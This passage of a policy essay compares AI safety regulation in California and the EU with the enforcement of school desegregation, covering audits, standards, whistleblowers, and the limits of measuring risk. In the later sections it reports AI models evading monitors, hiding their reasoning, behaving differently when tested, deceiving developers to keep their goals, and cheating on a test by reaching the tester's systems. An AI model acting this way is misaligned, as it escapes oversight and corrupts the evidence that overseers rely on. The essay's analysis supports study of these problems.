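Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. One pitfall is that an auditor chosen and paid by the developer has a reason to please the developer. Illinois forbids payment that depends on the result, but an auditor known for harsh reports may still get less work. AB 1 avoids this by having the state assign the evaluators.

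Embedded evaluators would also see more than an auditor who visits once a year. Mississippi hospitals could move beds before an announced visit, but a developer would struggle to stage its ordinary work for months. The developer could still keep evaluators out of important meetings, or discuss a worrying result only by phone. Evaluators who work beside the same people every day may come to see problems as the company does, or hope for a job there.

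That hope is realistic because there are few experts. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53 by Ziosi and colleagues, discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers now works at OpenAI. This doesn't show that their advice was biased, but a state that wants evaluators with no ties to developers will have few people to choose from. It may need to pay evaluators well and restrict the jobs they can take afterwards.

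Developers can fairly object that embedded evaluators give more people the chance to leak a model's weights or security plans. To reduce that risk, evaluators could work on the company's premises and computers, as long as they could record their findings and send them to the state without the company's permission.

An evaluator also needs a standard to apply, and the developer's own framework may be too weak to serve as one. In June 2026, two California lawmakers proposed a pair of bills that would set safety standards for independent assessments of AI systems and models (Webster, 2026, *California lawmakers partner on pair of AI regulation bills*).

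A California State Assembly committee's analysis of another 2026 bill defines an "advanced safety standard" and mentions the state board that oversees accountants. Accountancy is a useful comparison because accountants don't let each client decide what counts as profit. A similar arrangement for AI could keep the body that writes the standard, the evaluators who apply it, and the developers separate from one another.

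Developers would still try to influence the standard, and they would have good arguments for taking part, since they know the most about the models. Publishing the drafts and the objections to them would at least let outsiders see which requirements were dropped and who had opposed them.

### Standards that rise

Federal guidelines required a few Black pupils in white schools in 1965 and an end to racially identifiable schools by 1969. SB 53 has a much weaker process for tightening its requirements. A state department recommends changes to the law's definitions each year, but the legislature has to adopt them, and new definitions alone would not require better safeguards. The EU's requirement for "state of the art" testing can become stricter without a new law. SB 27's caps could change every quarter.

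If the standard follows the best practice in the industry, a company that invents a better test makes its own future duties harder. Developers would have a reason to keep good tests secret or not to develop them. A schedule announced years in advance avoids this, because no company can lower next year's requirement by doing less this year. But legislators would have to guess which precautions will make sense by then.

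Frequent changes to the cap also make planning difficult, because the cap might fall during a long training run. California could apply a new cap only to runs that begin after it takes effect, but developers would then hurry to start large runs before each quarterly decision.

### Employees and injured parties

Hospital workers helped expose staged wards, and SB 53 offers some protection to their counterparts in AI. The California Legislature's analysis describes enhanced protections for employees who report safety violations, but the Act limits these to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a problem would have to rely on more general laws. AB 1 would strengthen the protections. In the EU, the AI Office has opened separate channels for whistleblowers, for complaints and for companies that build on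 someone else's model, according to Mätzler.

A developer that feared whistleblowers could limit how many people know about an incident, which would also make it easier to identify anyone who reported it. It could then dismiss that employee months later, citing poor performance. Reports can also be false or mistaken, for example when an employee sees an alarming result without knowing that colleagues have already dealt with it. Regulators can limit the harm from such reports by checking them confidentially before accusing anyone.

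People outside the company have fewer options. Hugging Face detected the July attack on its own systems, but it could not sue for penalties under SB 53 because only the Attorney General can. Black families, by contrast, could sue a school board themselves. One of the bills Bonta supports for 2027 deals with developers' liability, according to White.

Private lawsuits would keep some pressure on developers if a future attorney general lost interest in enforcing the law. They might also produce many weak claims, and a company worried about being sued could have its lawyers review every safety document and remove anything frank. Private lawsuits also wouldn't work well alone, since injured people often can't tell which model harmed them. Before 1964, desegregation lawsuits by individual families had reached only a small share of Southern school districts.

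### When regulating one company makes another less careful

Many companies adapt a general-purpose model for customers such as hospitals or law firms. Regulating these adapters has some appeal, because they are the last to work on a product before people use it. But Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how a weak rule for adapters can make the final product less safe. Their model has four steps:

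1. A regulator sets a minimum level of safety for the developer, the adapter or both.
2. The developer decides how much to invest in the model's performance and safety.
3. The adapter can add more of each, but cannot reduce either.
4. The two companies share the revenue, which rises with both performance and safety.

In the simplest example, each unit of safety brings in 1 unit of revenue, which the two companies split equally. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.25, so the product's total safety is 0.5. Each company then receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, leaving 0.1875.

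Now suppose that the law requires the adapter's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.4, which is below its current level of 0.5. The developer can now add no safety, knowing that the adapter must make up the difference. The developer receives half of 0.4, or 0.2, and spends nothing. It earns more than before, and the product's safety falls to 0.4.

| Minimum safety required | Safety of the product | Developer's return from safety | Adapter's return from safety |
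|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Adapter's product: 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Developer's model: 0.5; adapter's product: 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the last row, by contrast, the law makes both companies contribute, safety doubles, and both earn more than they did without regulation. They could not get this result from a private promise, because the adapter would earn more by cutting its contribution once the developer had invested. The developer would expect that and invest less from the start.

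Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule for adapters will backfire whenever costs have this general form and both companies would invest in safety and performance without regulation. The problem does not arise when the law regulates only the developer, so the American frontier laws, whose duties fall on developers, avoid it. The result is a stronger argument against replacing those laws with rules that cover only uses of AI.

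Several of the assumptions are unrealistic. The model treats safety as one number that a regulator can measure, and it assumes that companies meet the minimum or leave the market, so it leaves out token compliance. It also assumes that customers pay more for safer products. That may be true of a medical assistant that gives fewer wrong answers, but customers have less reason to pay for protection against a pandemic that would mostly harm other people. If the market did not reward safety at all, companies would provide none without regulation, and a weak rule could not make things worse. Laufer and colleagues also note that adapting a model can damage its safety, which their third step rules out.

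### Small firms, incumbents and old rules

Many compliance costs are no lower for a small company than for a large one. If evaluators, reports and lawyers cost a developer $5 million a year, that is 5% of a $100 million research budget but only 0.05% of a $10 billion one. A large developer might therefore accept a strict law partly because it would hurt smaller rivals more.

AB 1 limits this by reserving its strongest duties for companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. Spending is in one respect a better test than revenue, which SB 53 uses, because a well-funded start-up can train a dangerous model before it sells anything. But a company could try to stay below the limit by counting some research as product engineering or moving it to a partner. The bill's lower computing threshold would also bring more developers under the basic duties, including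 some that are far from the frontier.

Mowshowitz rejects the claim that the bills favour the leading companies. He argues that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be at a disadvantage because the serious restrictions apply only to frontier developers. His argument is convincing for SB 27's caps, which would slow the leaders and leave smaller companies free to catch up. But a company close to the top five would have a reason to stay in sixth place or understate its progress. The caps could also help foreign competitors, which California can't inspect. If those competitors took fewer precautions, the law might slow the most careful developers without making the world safer.

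Some tests will also become outdated, and a computing threshold covers more companies as chips get cheaper. Regulators can update tests faster than legislators, so it makes sense for a statute to set the duties and dates and leave the choice of tests to an agency. The agency would need its own deadline, because companies could otherwise ask for a postponement by arguing that the standard wasn't ready, as they did in Europe.

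## Where does the comparison with desegregation break down?

A judge in 1968 could see how far New Kent County had desegregated by counting the pupils in two schools. AI regulators can't check for catastrophic risk this way, because safety laws are meant to prevent disasters that have not happened yet.

### A record without accidents

Suppose a careful developer runs a 0.1% risk of disaster with each model it releases, and a careless one runs a 5% risk. The careful developer has a 99% chance of getting through ten releases without a disaster, but the careless one still has a 60% chance. If an inspector initially thought a developer was equally likely to be either kind, ten releases without a disaster should raise the inspector's estimate that it is careful to only 62%.

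Each additional year of data adds little evidence. If the risk stayed the same every year, it would take about 300 years without a disaster to rule out an annual risk above 1% with 95% confidence. Developers also replace their models every few months, so an old model's record is weak evidence about a new one.

Regulators could instead count smaller failures, which happen more often. An agent that gets round a restriction may do no harm, but a company has a problem if its agents do so every week. California's complaint against OpenAI mentions more than 80 incidents of lost control, enough to compare one period with another. Such a count would be imperfect, as were the school figures, which missed segregation between classrooms.

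The count also depends on somebody noticing the failures. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, a British government research body, defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Developers often use a second AI model to monitor the first by reading its actions, the reasoning it writes out as it works, or both.

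Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked the properties that make monitoring possible while UK AISI tested new models before release. Many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when asked to. Recent models also got past a monitor more often when the monitor could see only their actions.

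If a developer reports 80 incidents one year and 40 the next, its models may be behaving better or its monitors may be missing more incidents. School officials did not have this problem, because they could count pupils as reliably one year as the next.

Tests before release are also an uncertain guide to ordinary use, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, as O'Brien explains in *Evaluation Awareness*. Regulators can't simply adjust for this, because the error can go either way. *SayDo* (2026), which tests how safely AI models control robots, found that one model acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous tasks when its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% when it didn't. But Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable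 real use.

So the outcome test that worked for schools can't simply be applied to catastrophic risk, but it can still work for a developer's more concrete duties. If officials can see the records, they can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, or reported an incident within 15 days, about as easily as they can check a school's enrolment.

### Does it matter what developers want?

Most Southern school boards opposed desegregation itself, while many AI developers say they want safe models. *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (Moon, 2026) quotes OpenAI as doubting that the industry has solved its problems well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". But developers also compete, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that the pace of development can push companies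 to put speed ahead of managing risk.

An example with invented figures shows how a company can want a rule and still try to evade it. A safeguard costs $50 million and delays release. A developer that adopts it alone also loses $200 million in sales to faster rivals. Its managers care about safety and would pay $80 million for the protection.

- If no law requires the safeguard, adopting it costs the company $250 million, so the managers go without.
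- If a law makes every developer adopt it, nobody loses sales to a faster rival. The safeguard costs $50 million and the managers value it at $80 million, so they support the law.
- Once the law is in force, a company that quietly does less than its rivals saves $50 million and could take $200 million in sales from them. The managers are tempted again.

A shared goal should therefore affect which laws developers support more than how they behave once those laws pass. A segregationist school board had reason to resist any rule that worked, but a developer has reason to welcome a strict rule if it binds competitors equally. OpenAI's request for a tougher SB 53 is consistent with this. The developer may still write a vague framework under that rule.

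On competition, hospitals are a closer comparison to AI developers than schools are. A hospital that integrated alone risked losing white patients to a segregated competitor, but that risk shrank when Medicare required both to integrate. Edelman's research on employers also showed that sincerely trying to comply doesn't guarantee results.

Motive matters more to how a regulator should respond. A developer that fears its competitors may comply if assured that they face the same inspection, whereas a segregationist school board would have kept looking for ways to avoid desegregating.

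### Rights and risks

Lloyd Gaines had a personal right to study law in Missouri. School boards wronged identifiable children every day that segregation lasted. But a developer that publishes a vague framework may never hurt anyone, and if its model does cause a disaster, nobody could have named the victims in advance.

The moral comparison is much weaker because the harm from AI is uncertain. It would be unfair to judge a company that reads SB 53 narrowly as harshly as a school board that kept Black children in inferior schools. But uncertain harm still matters. A 1% chance of an accident that kills 10,000 people amounts to 100 deaths on average, and the people at risk have usually had no say in whether to take that chance.

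Excessive caution about AI can also do harm. A court that desegregated a district sooner than the board wanted gave children something the state already owed them, but a regulator that holds back a safe model for a year deprives people of its benefits, perhaps in medicine or research. Legislators can reasonably weigh those benefits against the risk, whereas the Supreme Court would not let judges treat white opposition as a reason to delay desegregation.

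The laws also differ in how easily they can be changed. Neither a school board nor its state legislature could repeal the Fourteenth Amendment, so Alabama's pupil placement law tried to get around a right that the state could not remove. SB 53 is an ordinary statute. A developer that asks legislators to narrow it is using the normal process, and if they agree, the law's purpose has changed. A judge may also hesitate to read a law broadly when its aims include both safety and innovation.

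However, some of the pressure that worked in the 1960s also came from ordinary statutes. Congress could have repealed Title VI, and hospitals integrated quickly because they needed Medicare's money. The evidence about incentives therefore doesn't depend on a constitutional right. The comparison is weaker for courts, because judges redrew attendance zones and reassigned teachers to enforce a constitutional right, and they are unlikely to take over a company's research programme to enforce a disclosure law.

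### Companies that can move and products that change

Unlike a school district, an AI developer can leave the country, but moving achieves little when the law applies wherever its customers are. To escape the EU's rules, a developer has to give up the European market. White families who moved to the suburbs to avoid a desegregation plan gave up much less.

Developers also helped shape their own rules, by lobbying and by writing the voluntary frameworks that legislators later borrowed. School boards had allies in state legislatures but could not write the ruling in *Brown*. The employers Edelman studied are the better precedent, because judges came to accept policies those employers had devised.

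How quickly AI changes is a more serious problem for the comparison. New Kent had the same two schools every year, whereas a developer may sell several models in a year and change each one after release. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws should therefore cover companies rather than particular models. One of their examples is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that could outperform many frontier models in mathematics and coding. It would almost certainly have fallen below the computing threshold in SB 1047, the vetoed California bill.

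Even measuring the computing power used to develop a model is difficult. Developers restart failed training runs and use other models to generate training data, and some future models may keep learning after release. A regulator would have to decide which of these operations to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that companies could exploit those decisions to stay just below the threshold.

A law could instead cover any model with dangerous properties, but experts disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. In some experiments, models have tried to deceive their developers to avoid losing their original goals, and researchers dispute whether this predicts what models will do in ordinary use. The law would also give developers a reason not to look for dangerous properties, because finding one would bring their model under it.

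Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest regulating any company that spends more than, for example, $1 billion a year on frontier research and development. Regulators could then examine the company's procedures as a whole, including how it protects secrets and vets employees. They compare AI developers with banks, where a failure in procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so drug regulators can concentrate on the product.

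### The case for flexible duties

New Kent's board had an obvious way to desegregate, so the freedom to choose its own method mainly helped it avoid desegregating. AI developers have no equally obvious way to make their models safe. Bengio and colleagues write that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood and that new abilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. A legislature that prescribed one set of precautions now could easily choose the wrong ones.

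Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that companies adapt to whatever rules a regulator writes. If the law puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, a company may split such a system into parts that each fall outside the category. The harm then moves to where fewer people are watching. Paz recommends that regulators treat each rule as an experiment, simulate how companies might respond, and revise the rule afterwards. Paz offers no new data, but pupils' move to private academies is a real example of the pattern.

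These arguments are strong reasons to let developers choose their methods, but much weaker reasons to let them avoid explaining or proving what they did. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on how strict the duties should be, and they think the main task of regulation, at least for now, is to help the public and policymakers understand the risks. A framework from which readers learn nothing fails at that task. Ziosi and colleagues likewise combine flexibility with verification by public bodies. Ball joined OpenAI, which has an interest in flexible rules, after writing his paper with Ramakrishnan.

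Disagreement among experts also gives AI developers an excuse that school boards rarely had. A developer that skips a test can nearly always find a respectable researcher who thinks the test is worthless, and the researcher may be right. A regulator can respond by asking which test the company ran instead and what the results were.

### When a measure becomes a target

Suppose a regulator decides to judge developers by results and requires their agents to take fewer than 5 unauthorised actions per million. One company's agents take 1 million actions a month, of which 20 are unauthorised. It has three ways to meet the target:

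1. It can improve the agents until they take only 4 unauthorised actions.
2. It can give them another 9 million trivial tasks, such as checking the time. The rate falls to 2 per million, although the same 20 unauthorised actions still happen.
3. It can make its monitor ignore doubtful cases, so that the monitor finds only 4 of the 20.

A measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to improve the number by any means available. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart.

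An AI model can also game a test without anyone at the company intending it. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a cybersecurity test that was impossible to solve because of a set-up mistake. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's testing systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. The institute treats its counts of cheating as minimums because its monitor may have missed some cases.

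Companies can game better testing methods too. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes a way to restrict safety claims to what the tests support. It also warns that companies could borrow its vocabulary to create "an appearance of audit rigour" without doing the underlying work. Its requirements for reproducing results are meant to expose companies that do this.

In *Green*, the Supreme Court reduced the problem by looking at more than pupil numbers, since a school board could manipulate one measure more easily than several. An AI regulator could compare a developer's incident rate with its raw counts, its monitor's settings and outside reports. That would catch the company with 9 million trivial tasks, but not an incident that left no trace in any of those records.

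### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen, a private company in a competitive market, had to meet a numerical limit on the nitrogen oxides its cars emitted. It fitted diesel cars with software that detected the official laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned the emission controls fully on during the test. On the road, some of these cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit.

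In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University reported much higher emissions when they tested the cars on the road with portable measuring equipment. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. It admitted using the software in September 2015, after American regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation.

Several findings from desegregation therefore apply to private firms with no racial motive. Official approval hid Volkswagen's gaming of the test, and outsiders exposed it. Regulators questioned the company for a year but got an answer only when they threatened to withhold permission to sell its cars. The precise limit made the gaming easy to prove, though it did not prevent it.

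The road test is harder to copy for AI. Outsiders can test the models that the public uses, but not the ones that a company keeps for itself. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison of safety tests with real use comes close to a road test, but they made it inside OpenAI, with usage records that outsiders don't have. Also, no law limits catastrophic risk in terms that an instrument could measure.

### Which findings carry over?

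A finding about desegregation is more likely to apply to AI developers if it depends only on who holds the information and who bears the burden, and if it also held for employers, hospitals or Volkswagen. It is less likely to apply if it depends on an easily measured goal, a known remedy or hostility to integration.

| Finding | Does it transfer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations that decide what counts as compliance often do less than the rule's authors wanted | Yes | School boards and employers both did this, with different motives |
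| A signed assurance is poor evidence of conduct | Yes | Hospitals signed and stayed segregated; Volkswagen's cars passed official tests |
| Delay pays when the conduct can continue in the meantime | Yes | A developer can earn money from a model while a dispute goes on |
| Outsiders and employees find things that official checks miss | Yes, for models they can see | Hospital workers and university researchers both did so, but few people can see internal models |
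| Withholding money or permission changes conduct quickly | Weakly | Hospital and car inspectors knew what to look for; AI inspectors often don't |
| Judging results works better than judging plans | Weakly | It suits reporting duties and small failures better than rare disasters |
| Resistance lasts until enforcement makes it expensive | Weakly | Developers may welcome a costly rule if it binds their rivals too |
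| A court can impose a better plan | No | Judges had workable plans for integrating schools, but nobody has one for making a frontier model safe |
| White-controlled boards would forgo about $1,200 per pupil to keep desegregation to a token level | No | The figure reflects white opposition to integration in the 1960s |
| Strong enforcement can largely achieve a rule's goal within a decade | No | Officials knew how to integrate schools and could count the results |
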